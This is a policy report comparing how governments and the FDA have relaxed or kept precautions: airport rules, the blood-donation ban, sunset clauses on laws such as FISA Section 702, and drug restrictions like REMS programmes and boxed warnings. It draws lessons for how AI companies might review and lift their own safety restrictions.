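A government deadline helped, but some airports needed more time. British airports were supposed to have the scanners by 1 June 2024, and AP News' *UK airports given more time to get new scanners in place* (2024) reported that Heathrow, Gatwick and several others would get extensions. The loosening wasn't always permanent. London City Airport raised its liquid limit to two litres after it began using the scanners in 2023, but Shortlist's *Heathrow Airport now lets you take your big shampoo* notes that the limit returned to 100 millilitres in June 2024.

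The United States still limits most liquids to 3.4 ounces (about 100 millilitres). In September 2026, CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported that officials were considering an exception for water bottles, only for some travellers the government had already vetted.

### Why the speeds differed

These cases can't show how often governments relax precautions, since each is well known partly because the precaution was relaxed. There is no matching list of the precautions that governments adopted in the same decades and kept. Researchers' choice of rules to study can create a similar problem. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* quotes a warning by Hahn and Tetlock that academics may pick rules likely to give them a publishable finding. The count also depends on its date, since anyone who had checked in 2014 would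 have classed the blood donation bar and both American airport rules as permanent.

The cases are more useful for comparing what helped and what got in the way.

| | DNA research | Blood donation | Airport shoes and liquids |
|---|---|---|---|
| From strict rule to first major loosening | 2 years (1976–1978) | 30 years (1985–2015) | About 19 years for US shoes, 17 for liquids at London City |
| New data | Laboratory tests and expert review | Australian experience, then US monitoring | Scanner trials for liquids, no published results for shoes |
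| Substitute safeguard | Weakened bacteria | Much better HIV tests | Better scanners |
| Who bore the cost | Organised scientists | Excluded donors, with campaigners and later blood banks on their side | Millions of passengers, each mildly inconvenienced |
| Who had to review the rule | A standing committee | The FDA and its advisers, with no deadline | Security agencies, with no regular public review |

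A substitute safeguard wasn't enough by itself to get a rule relaxed. Blood banks had much better tests more than a decade before the FDA made its first change, whereas NIH began relaxing its guidelines within two years. Organised groups pressed for change in both cases, but the scientists, unlike the excluded donors, could run the decisive experiments themselves and sat on the committee that considered the results. There are too few cases to tell which advantage mattered most.

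Biologists blocked by an AI model are more like the donors, because they can't test how much harm the blocked answers would do and have no seat on the body that decides.

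## Whether sunset clauses end the rules they are attached to

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The FDA's ban on blood donation by gay and bisexual men had no such clause, so the agency never had to decide by a deadline whether to keep it. But legislatures renew most of the agencies and laws that reach their sunset dates. When a well-known law has lapsed, the cause has often been political deadlock rather than evidence that people no longer needed it.

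### How a sunset clause works

The only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, as Gersen points out in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), is that a temporary law expires if nobody acts. Legislators can repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, so the difference matters mainly when they disagree or are busy with something else.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 80% chance of wanting to keep a rule. A permanent rule ends only if all three want it gone, so its chance of surviving is about 99% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A rule that has reached its sunset date survives only if all three want to keep it, so its chance is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real politicians influence each other and Congress can override a veto, so the gap is usually smaller.

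Gersen recounts that Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, wanted an end date on a law taxing imports because the president or a single chamber could otherwise block its repeal.

Sunset clauses take three main forms. With a fixed expiry, the rule ends on a set date, and anyone who wants to keep it must get it passed again. If the clause also requires a review, someone must evaluate the rule before that date and report to the people who will decide whether to keep it. With periodic renewal votes, legislators vote yes or no at short intervals, often with no chance to change the text.

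The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes a typical sunset law as a threat of elimination combined with a framework for review. A fixed expiry date carries that threat but doesn't provide for a review. Obama's drive to review existing rules didn't threaten to eliminate them, so an agency could keep a rule by doing nothing.

### The record of sunset reviews

Texas has the best-documented system. Most state agencies there end on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. Before the legislature decides, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff publish their own report, and the commission, most of whose members are legislators, holds a public hearing and makes recommendations. The staff must consider whether the agency could be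 less restrictive and still protect the public.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the reviews) and another 54 whose work it moved elsewhere or merged. About five in six reviews left the agency in place. The total includes repeat reviews and a few bodies that can't be abolished this way, so an agency's chance of eventually being abolished is higher than 7%.

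Texas agencies often change when the legislature renews them. The legislature has enacted 80% of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations since 2001. If AI restrictions followed the same pattern, reviews would often narrow them but seldom end them.

Legislators can also postpone the deadline. For example, a 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature moved the end date for the state's higher education board from 2025 to 2029.

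Other states had less success. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that 36 states adopted sunset laws after Colorado passed the first in 1976. By January 1989 these laws had ended 325 government bodies, about nine per state. Florida ended 90 but created 104 new ones. By then, twelve states had repealed or suspended their laws, and most of these had part-time legislators with too few staff to do the reviews properly.

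More states later gave up sunset reviews. Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of 45 states had tried them and half of those 32 had stopped. South Carolina stopped in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

Researchers disagree about whether the reviews removed anything important. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who guessed that states had ended only trivial rules that they would have repealed anyway. One exception is Florida, which used its sunset law in 1980 to end its regulation of trucking, which dated from 1929, even though the state's trucking association lobbied to keep it.

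The Maine Wire (2022), a conservative news site, cites a 2016 study of all 50 states that called sunset provisions "the single most important policy" for reducing regulation. But states that adopt strong sunset provisions may already want less regulation. A fall in the number of rules doesn't show that the states removed the right ones.

Australia applies sunsets to rules rather than agencies. Most of its legislative instruments, the detailed rules that ministers and officials make under acts of parliament, expire about ten years after registration. A department that wants to keep one normally has to remake it, though the attorney-general can postpone the date. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* describes similar provisions in some US states, where agencies must act to keep their rules in force. This arrangement should clear out forgotten rules, but it is less likely to end a rule that the department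 still wants, because the department starts the renewal.

### Five laws with end dates

The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large ammunition magazines began in September 1994 and expired ten years later, even though the Senate had voted to extend it and President Bush had said he would sign an extension. The Senate approved the extension 52 to 47 in March 2004, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on an extension.

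A 2004 study for the Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, gave Congress no clear reason either to keep the federal assault weapons ban or to drop it. The study found that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure reliably. But owners had been allowed to keep the weapons and magazines they already had, so the ban had not yet had its full effect.

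Surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lasted longer. Congress passed the act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made most of them permanent. It kept renewing three other powers, including one to demand business records, until they lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of an extension, but President Trump threatened a veto and neither became law. Investigators could still use the lapsed powers in cases that had begun earlier.

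The deadlines did help reformers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection as part of the deal to extend it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a more recent case. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was shorter than the earlier ones (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*). The Washington Times (2026) reported two stopgap extensions in April 2026, of 10 and then 45 days, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

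Accounts differ on why Section 702 lapsed. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew his choice of Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Neither account reports that Congress found the surveillance no longer useful.

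The surveillance also continued, because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, up to a year after the court issued them (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Their last day is 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November 2026 supporters were trying to restore the law before the new Congress took office, and as of 18 November it was unclear whether that year's defence bill would include it.

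Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. Its powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them, with changes, until a permanent law replaced them in 2001.

By contrast, ministers ended some of the powers in the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 early, and most of the rest expired after two years, as planned. They could have extended individual powers by up to six months and did so for only a few. But they gave up little by letting the act expire, because the worst of the pandemic had passed and most lockdown rules had been made under a different law, from 1984.

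| Law | What renewal required | Evidence available | Attached to other business? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US assault weapons ban | A new law | Study with unclear results | Yes, in the failed Senate attempt | Expired in 2004 |
| Three temporary surveillance powers (US) | A new law | Some official audits | Sometimes, including spending bills | Renewed until 2020, then lapsed |
| Section 702 (US) | A new law | Yearly statistics and court reviews | Yes, in a 2023 extension | Renewed until 2026, then lapsed |
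| 1974 terrorism act (UK) | A yes-or-no vote in each house | Independent reviews from the 1980s | No | Replaced by a permanent law in 2001 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | Regulations made by ministers | Government reports every two months | No | Mostly ended by March 2022 |

### Why some lapsed and others didn't

Whether a law lapsed seems to have depended most on how many people had to agree to renew it. All three American laws eventually lapsed because renewal needed the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president. A British government usually controls the House of Commons and can win a simple renewal vote, so renewal depended largely on what ministers wanted. Canada required a similar vote to renew two of its anti-terrorism powers, but in 2007 it had a minority government, and the opposition parties defeated the renewal by 159 to 124. The powers ended, although Parliament restored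 them in 2013.

Reviews gave legislators better information, but nobody had to act on it. In 1987 Viscount Colville, whom the British government had appointed to review its terrorism powers, recommended giving up the power to ban suspects from parts of the United Kingdom, but ministers kept it until 1998.

Reviews can have more effect when opponents are strong enough to threaten to let a rule lapse. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches of the collected data for Americans' communications fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the 2024 law, so the renewal can't explain the whole drop, but the approaching deadline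 was probably one reason the FBI acted.

Attaching a renewal to a popular or necessary bill usually makes it easier to pass, because legislators can't vote against the renewal without voting against the rest of the bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports the law, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived because he expected the new members to pass "a very different 702". Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, argues that mass surveillance is too important to put into a must-pass bill. But the tactic can fail, as it did in 2004, when the weapons ban extension was defeated along with the bill it was attached to.

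Five famous laws can't show how often sunsets end rules in general. Four of the five gave powers to governments, which had a reason to want them renewed. The weapons ban is the closest to an AI safety restriction because it was the only one that mainly restricted what people could buy. It was also the only one that Congress never renewed.

### The argument over automatic expiry

Gersen thinks legislators should normally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a danger that is new, vivid and potentially catastrophic, and they press politicians to act before there is much evidence. A temporary law lets politicians act at once and reconsider when the fear has faded and more is known. An AI company is in a similar position when it launches a much more capable model.

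Kysar (2011) replies in *Lasting legislation* that sunsets lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. An expiry date doesn't produce information unless someone collects it. Gersen also concedes that legislators may examine a law less carefully because they think of it as temporary. If so, a sunset clause could lead to more bad rules, even if it helps remove some later.

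Another objection to sunset clauses is that they can lead to more lobbying. Suppose a law is worth v a year to an industry, and a benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now. Gersen shows that a permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.9, that is 10v, while a law that ends after five years is worth only about 4.1v. The industry should therefore spend less to get the temporary law, but it may have to lobby again every five years. If it expects a 90% chance of renewal each time, the temporary law is worth about 8.7v. So when everyone expects legislators to renew a law, a sunset clause takes away little of the law's value and mostly adds rounds of lobbying.

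Gersen suggests that these repeated rounds might make lobbyists more honest, because legislators could punish them later for misleading claims. But his own case study is evidence against this. After September 2001, supporters of a federal insurance scheme argued that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure because, unlike hurricanes, it was unpredictable. They didn't stress that insurers had sought similar government support for natural disasters for years. Congress renewed the scheme in 2005 anyway, on somewhat stricter terms, and Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for this part of his theory.

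Sunset clauses also create uncertainty for people who have to plan around a rule. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has argued that they needn't, since everyone knows the expiry date in advance, whereas legislators can change a permanent law at any time. Her argument is stronger for laws that last ten years than for laws that legislators extend by 10 days and then by 45.

The most serious objection to sunset clauses on safety rules is that inaction can remove a protection people still need. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, though nobody had decided to end licensing. The two chambers had disagreed about moving the board's work to another agency. The governor had to use emergency powers to keep the board going until the next regular session.

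A grace period reduces this danger by giving legislators time to correct a mistake. Texas agencies can take up to a year to close, and the court orders under Section 702 had a similar effect. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can also change behaviour that doesn't depend on enforcement, and that this change can continue after the law expires. Such lasting changes offer little protection when an AI classifier stops blocking a subject, because anyone who still wants a dangerous answer can then ask for it.

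### Which form suits a safety restriction

An AI company that puts a sunset clause on its own restriction would usually decide alone whether to renew it, so it wouldn't face the deadlock that ended the American laws. It could renew the restriction indefinitely, as British governments did with their terrorism powers. It could also let the restriction expire without testing how many more harmful requests would get through, and then tell critics that the restriction had always been temporary.

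A fixed expiry is still reasonable where mistakes do limited damage and the company can quickly reverse them, as with Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations. The main danger in such cases is that nobody at the company gets round to lifting the limit, and a fixed date addresses that directly.

A restriction on something like growing dangerous pathogens should have a mandatory review date, but it should stay in place if the review is late or inconclusive. This removes the threat of expiry that makes sunset clauses work, so there would need to be some other penalty for missing the date, and it should fall on the company rather than on the people the restriction protects.

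A company could also attach the sunset clause to the loosening. It might open a blocked subject for six months, then restore the block unless tests of what the classifier misses supported keeping the subject open. If nobody followed up, the block would return. Users would have to plan for losing access again, and the company couldn't take back answers it had already given, so it would still need good evidence before the trial began.

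## How restrictions on approved drugs are lifted

The FDA sets review dates but no expiry dates for its strictest drug restrictions, so a restriction stays in force when a review is late or inconclusive. About four in five of the special safety programmes the agency has approved since 2008 are no longer active, but many of those required little more than a leaflet for patients. Nearly all the programmes still active control who can prescribe, dispense or receive a drug. When the FDA has lifted a serious restriction, it has usually relied on data about people who took the drug while the restriction was in force.

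### The FDA's restrictions, from mildest to strictest

Every prescription drug has a label, a document for doctors that lists its approved uses, doses and known risks. For most drugs, the FDA considers updating the label enough when new risks appear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*.

A boxed warning is the strongest warning a drug label can carry. It has a black border and, according to a University of Connecticut (2026) course for pharmacists, can't exceed 20 lines. It alerts doctors to a risk of death or serious injury but doesn't stop them from prescribing the drug. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) cite evidence that doctors often don't follow these warnings.

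A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, adds conditions beyond those on a drug's label. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007, after several approved drugs turned out to have deadly side effects. The mildest REMS requires only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest can require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, limit a drug to hospitals, or make patients show a safe blood test result before each supply. Certified prescribers are roughly equivalent to the vetted users in an AI company's trusted access programme.

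| | Effect | Who can ask the FDA to ease it | Scheduled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label warning | Informs doctors | The manufacturer, or anyone by petition | None |
| Boxed warning | Informs doctors more prominently | The manufacturer, or anyone by petition | None |
| REMS | Can limit who prescribes, dispenses or receives the drug | The manufacturer, or anyone by petition | By 18 months, by 3 years and in the seventh year |

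The FDA makes the final decision in all three cases. It often asks a committee of outside experts to vote first, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

Adding a warning is easier than removing one. A manufacturer can usually strengthen an ordinary warning as soon as it notifies the FDA, but it needs approval before weakening one. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) explains that to require a boxed warning, the FDA needs plausible evidence linking the drug to a serious risk, but not proof that the drug caused the harm. The paper adds that there are no proper rules for removing a boxed warning.

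Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, a manufacturer can propose removing any part of a REMS programme at any time if it gives an adequate rationale. The FDA can also order the manufacturer to propose a change, for safety or to reduce the burden on health care. Before it acts, the agency must consult the office that reviewed the drug and the office that tracks its safety after approval.

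The FDA normally has 180 days to decide. National Law Review lists ending a REMS among the major changes, which a company can't make before the FDA decides. Minor changes can take effect after 30 days, according to RAPS (2019), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

The manufacturer must assess the programme against each of its stated goals on a fixed timetable and can face fines if it doesn't. But the law doesn't specify a result that would end the programme.

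### How many REMS have ended

The FDA had approved 312 REMS by February 2024, of which 67 were still active, according to *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (Eglovitch, 2024). The other 245, or 79%, had ended. The agency has also approved more than 700 modifications, a little over two per programme, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*. Some of these made the programmes stricter.

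More than half of the programmes that ended did so because of one policy change. *Don't sell out safety* reports that in 2011 the FDA began releasing 145 less toxic drugs from the 222 programmes it had originally authorised. *Declaring Victory*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, explains that the agency had decided that a mandatory patient leaflet no longer automatically required a REMS. Patients still got the leaflets under other rules. The FDA hadn't learned that each of these drugs was safer than it had thought, so the 79% figure is a poor guide to how often it lifts restrictions that keep people from a drug.

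Most of the remaining programmes are strict. In May 2023, 59 of the 63 active REMS included conditions such as certification, required tests or registries, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

Many programmes also last a long time. FDA researchers found that 26 of the 60 programmes active in September 2022 were at least seven years old. Thirteen of those had undergone major changes since their seventh year. These figures can't show how long a typical programme lasts, because a sample of active programmes leaves out short-lived ones that have already ended.

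A scheduled review can be inconclusive. In the same study, the FDA didn't have enough data to tell whether nine of the 26 older programmes were meeting their goals at their latest review. Of the other 17, nine were meeting their goals, four were partly meeting them and four weren't.

A good result may not show whether a programme can end. Six of the nine successful programmes had met their goals since their first year, yet all six were still running. If the goal is for every pharmacy to check a blood test before handing over the drug, meeting it shows that pharmacies follow the rule, but not what would happen to patients if the checks stopped. A 2013 inspector general's report, which *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* cites, questioned whether the FDA had enough evidence to judge if REMS were working.

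### How often the FDA adds and removes boxed warnings

The FDA added 65 boxed warnings, revised 151 and removed 9 between January 2015 and January 2024, according to a count by Rajendran and colleagues. It added about seven for each one it removed.

Removals made up less than 4% of the 225 label changes in this count. *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications* (Slade, Lynch and Dickerson, 2025) cites the count but gives that figure as the share of all boxed warnings that the FDA later removes. Bindel and Seifert found 626 drugs with boxed warnings in December 2025. If the number was similar throughout the period, the FDA removed about one in 600 boxed warnings each year. This rate is rough and uses data from before November 2025, when the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings on hormone treatments for menopause.

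One of the nine removals closely resembles the lifting of a launch-time restriction. When the FDA approved the bone drug teriparatide in 2002, it required a boxed warning about bone cancer because the drug had caused tumours in rats. It removed the warning 18 years later, in 2020, after long-term studies of patients had not found an increase in the disease.

The ratio of additions to removals is closer to even in some areas of medicine. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* followed 37 cancer drugs after approval. The number of boxed warnings rose for ten of them, fell for four and stayed the same for 23.

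### Restrictions often tighten after approval

Drug regulators often discover that they were too lenient at first. The main reason, according to the medical news site MDedge, is that most trials supporting an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Rare or slow side effects appear only when many more people take the drug.

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 to measure how often safety problems led to action after approval. By February 2017 the agency had withdrawn three of the drugs for safety reasons, added 61 boxed warnings and issued 59 safety alerts. Fricker's report on the study for the cancer news service ecancer gives a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first such event. Ten years after approval, 30.8% of the drugs had had at least one.

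*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a newer study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, found a lower share, with 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 (23.2%) having a safety action by the end of 2024. The share with an action within five years of approval fell from 20.7% to 14.4% after the 2007 law took effect, though chance could explain the difference.

Drugs that reach patients on early evidence often need more warnings later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through a faster route. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically after about two years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing's team didn't count, so the 69% isn't comparable with their 30.8%. Only six of the drugs got new boxed warnings.

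A drug usually starts with few restrictions, so there is more room to tighten them than there is for an AI model that starts with a wide safety margin. Still, these figures are a reason to distrust any plan that only allows restrictions to be loosened, because a developer should expect some of its early judgements about what is harmless to be wrong.

### Varenicline and becaplermin: what it takes to remove a warning

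Varenicline, which Pfizer sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA gave it a boxed warning in July 2009 after reports of hostility, depression and suicidal behaviour in people taking it. The reports couldn't show that the drug was responsible, because smokers have higher rates of mental illness than non-smokers and quitting can affect mood.

Five years later Pfizer asked the FDA to remove the warning. Mezher (2016), in *Researchers Call for Transparency When Black Box Warnings Are Removed*, reports that the company relied on five short observational studies, which compared people who had happened to take different treatments. The FDA consulted two advisory committees and kept the warning.

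The agency had also required Pfizer to run a randomised trial, known as EAGLES. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in April 2016. They randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, the drug bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. About half the smokers had a history of psychiatric illness. Neither the smokers nor their doctors knew who got which treatment.

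Among smokers without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline and 2.4% of those on placebo had a moderate or severe psychiatric problem. Among those with a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%. That 1.6-point difference could be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with up to 3.6 extra cases per 100 people on varenicline.

Ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove varenicline's boxed warning, four to reword it and five to keep it. The FDA removed it in December 2016 but kept an ordinary warning on the label, so it had not required proof that the drug was harmless. About a third of people taking varenicline abstained from smoking in the last weeks of treatment, compared with an eighth of those on placebo, so a warning that deterred smokers from taking it could lead to deaths.

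The FDA added a warning to becaplermin, a gel for diabetic foot ulcers sold as Regranex, on very little evidence, but required a great deal of evidence to remove it. Slade and colleagues describe an early analysis of insurance records in which cancer deaths were about five times as common among patients who had received at least three tubes. That estimate was based on four deaths. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2008, whereas the European regulator found the same data inconclusive and asked for a larger study.

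The larger study used the records of US military veterans. Researchers matched 6,429 patients who had used the gel with 6,429 similar patients who hadn't, and found 197 cancer deaths among the users and 206 among the others. The FDA had the reports by mid-2016, asked for several more analyses and removed the warning in 2018. (One of the three authors of this account runs the company that makes the gel, and another is a consultant to it, but the counts of deaths are hard to explain away.)

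Yeh, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim defend this unequal treatment in a 2016 article. According to Mezher's summary, they argue that the FDA should require "a greater burden of proof" to remove a boxed warning than to add one, because it has to act quickly when a danger appears and would confuse doctors if it kept reversing its decisions. They also want the FDA to hold a public hearing before each removal and publish its reasons afterwards.

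The higher standard makes sense when wrongly lifting a restriction would do much more damage than wrongly keeping it. It is harder to justify as a general rule, because it can leave a mistaken warning in place for years, harming patients who go without a useful drug. Anthropic took a similarly strict approach to removing Claude Opus 4's extra protections.

### Rosiglitazone: checking an old trial again

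In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients who took it, with a plausible range of 3% to 98%. The FDA added a boxed warning about heart attacks that year. In 2010 it decided to tighten controls much further, and by late 2011 patients could get the drug only if they enrolled in a REMS and used certified doctors and pharmacies.

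GlaxoSmithKline already had a large trial, RECORD, which had followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. The results, published in 2009, showed no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart disease. But doctors and patients had known who was taking rosiglitazone. An FDA reviewer argued that this could have affected which events the investigators reported, and his criticism undermined the reassuring result.

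The FDA required the company to have independent experts check the data again. A team at Duke University went back to the patient records and reclassified deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They estimated that the combined risk of these events was 5% lower with rosiglitazone than with the older drugs, with a plausible range from 22% lower to 17% higher. The original estimate was almost the same.

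In June 2013, 20 of the FDA's 26 advisers voted to relax or remove the restrictions. The agency decided that November to drop most of them, and it ended the REMS in December 2015. It also removed the boxed warning about heart attacks but kept a separate one about heart failure, because RECORD had confirmed that risk.

The new check was persuasive because it addressed the specific objection to the trial. It couldn't fix every weakness, since the experts could only examine recorded events. Wallach and colleagues (2020) later obtained patient-level data from the company's trials and estimated that heart problems overall were about a third more common with rosiglitazone, largely because of heart failure. Their estimate of the increase in heart attacks was much lower than the 2007 estimate and consistent with no increase.

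Commercial pressure probably had little influence on the decision. By 2013 the drug's sales had collapsed, so the company had much less to gain from the change than it would have six years earlier.

### Clozapine and CAR-T: ending a programme after long experience

Clozapine is often the only drug that helps people whose schizophrenia hasn't responded to other treatment. But it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. After eight patients in Finland died in 1975, manufacturers withdrew it in several countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had weekly blood tests and pharmacies dispensed the drug only after seeing the results.

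The blood-testing rule for clozapine produced the data that the FDA later needed to relax it. Alvir and colleagues (1993) studied 11,555 patients in the American registry and found that 73 had developed the blood disorder agranulocytosis, of whom two died. Most cases appeared in the first few months. In 1998 the FDA allowed testing every two weeks after six months of treatment, and in 2005 it allowed monthly testing after a year. In 2015 it lowered the blood count at which doctors had to stop the drug, and combined the manufacturers' separate registries into a single safety program (REMS).

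When a new version of the registry started in November 2021, many doctors and pharmacists couldn't access it. The FDA stopped enforcing parts of the programme so that patients wouldn't suddenly lose their medicine, because stopping it abruptly can bring back severe psychosis. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary. The FDA told pharmacies in February 2025 that it no longer expected them to check the registry, and formally ended the programme in June.

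The label still has a boxed warning and recommends regular blood tests. The FDA removed only the system that stopped patients from getting the drug if paperwork was missing. It did so more than 35 years after the drug's approval, although the basic pattern of risk was known within the first few years.

The FDA lifted restrictions on CAR-T therapies faster. In these treatments, doctors take a cancer patient's immune cells, genetically alter them to attack the cancer, and return them to the body. The altered cells can set off a dangerous immune reaction or damage the nervous system, so from the first approval in 2017 the FDA required hospitals to get certified, train their staff and keep at least two doses of an emergency drug ready for each patient.

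In June 2025 the FDA ended the REMS for all six therapies that had one, reasoning that specialists now knew how to recognise and treat these reactions. It also cut the time patients had to stay near the hospital from four weeks to two, and the time they had to avoid driving from eight weeks to two. The therapies kept their boxed warnings.

Nobody had run a trial comparing certified hospitals with uncertified ones, so the evidence was weaker than for varenicline. The FDA had taken a smaller step first, by approving a new CAR-T therapy without a REMS in November 2024. It had also required a boxed warning in 2024 about a different risk, new immune-cell cancers. By the end of 2023 it knew of 22 cases after more than 27,000 doses. The FDA can thus loosen restrictions on a product for one risk within about a year of tightening them for another.

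### Mifepristone: a loosening that the government reopened

Mifepristone ends early pregnancies when taken with a second drug, misoprostol. The FDA approved it in 2000 on condition that patients received it in person from a qualified provider. In 2016 the agency extended the drug's use from seven to ten weeks of pregnancy and cut the number of required visits. It stopped enforcing the in-person rule in 2021, during the pandemic, and removed it permanently in 2023. Prescribers and pharmacies still have to be certified, and patients have to sign an agreement form.

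RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a randomised trial of that form, in which patients who took a knowledge test before reading and signing it did as well as those who took the test afterwards. The form therefore seems to add little to what patients already know. A developer could test one part of an AI safeguard in a similar way without switching off the rest.

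The FDA made a mistake in 2016 when it stopped requiring prescribers to report serious side effects other than deaths. This weakened its later decisions, because it had less complete information when it considered whether to allow the drug by post. Opponents used this gap against the agency in court, and their case failed in 2024 only because the Supreme Court found that they had no right to sue.

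The pressure increased after Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, analysed insurance claims and reported serious complications in nearly 11% of cases, compared with under 0.5% in the trials described on the label. Critics objected that many of the events it counted weren't serious. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a new review, and in June 2026 the FDA launched a safety study, according to CBS News' *FDA launches safety study for abortion pill mifepristone, source says*.

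FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in court on 7 October, describes the study's design. The agency will compare complications among about 100,000 women who took mifepristone with complications in a comparison group of similar size, adjusting for differences between the groups. It will also search the data for unsuspected side effects. It expects results by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the REMS.

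The FDA faces pressure both to tighten and to loosen its conditions on the abortion pill. Some petitions ask it to restore the in-person rule, and Louisiana is suing because pills sent by post undermine its abortion ban. Clinicians who consider the existing conditions too strict brought two other lawsuits, in which courts in Hawaii and Virginia have ordered the agency to reconsider its 2023 decision. Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail* reports that the FDA asked an appeals court not to restore the in-person rule during the review. ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has blocked any change until the case returns to it, so the drug was still available by post in October.

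A study of this size can produce useful evidence even if officials ordered it for political reasons. But the FDA's court filing doesn't name a complication rate that would justify restoring the old rule. Without that threshold, the agency can interpret a small difference either way, and the losing side will have reason to suspect that the decision was political.

### What made loosening possible

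| Drug | Restriction | In force | New evidence | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | Boxed warning | 2009–2016 | Randomised trial of 8,144 smokers | Ordinary warning |
| Rosiglitazone | REMS limiting access | 2011–2015, mostly relaxed from 2013 | Independent recheck of a trial of 4,447 patients | Boxed warning about heart failure |
| Clozapine | Blood test required before each supply | 1989–2025 | Decades of patient records | Boxed warning and advice to test |
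| CAR-T therapies | Certified hospitals only | 2017–2025 | Clinical experience | Boxed warnings |
| Mifepristone | In-person dispensing | 2000–2021, formally until 2023 | Patient studies and experience during the pandemic | Certification and a signed form |

The FDA's power to order studies was decisive for varenicline and rosiglitazone. The evidence Pfizer chose for varenicline hadn't convinced the agency, but a trial the agency demanded did. Doernberg and colleagues also found that, among recently approved drugs, those with a required follow-up study tended to have their first safety action sooner. This may be because the FDA orders more studies of drugs it already worries about, but required studies can lead to tighter restrictions as well as looser ones.

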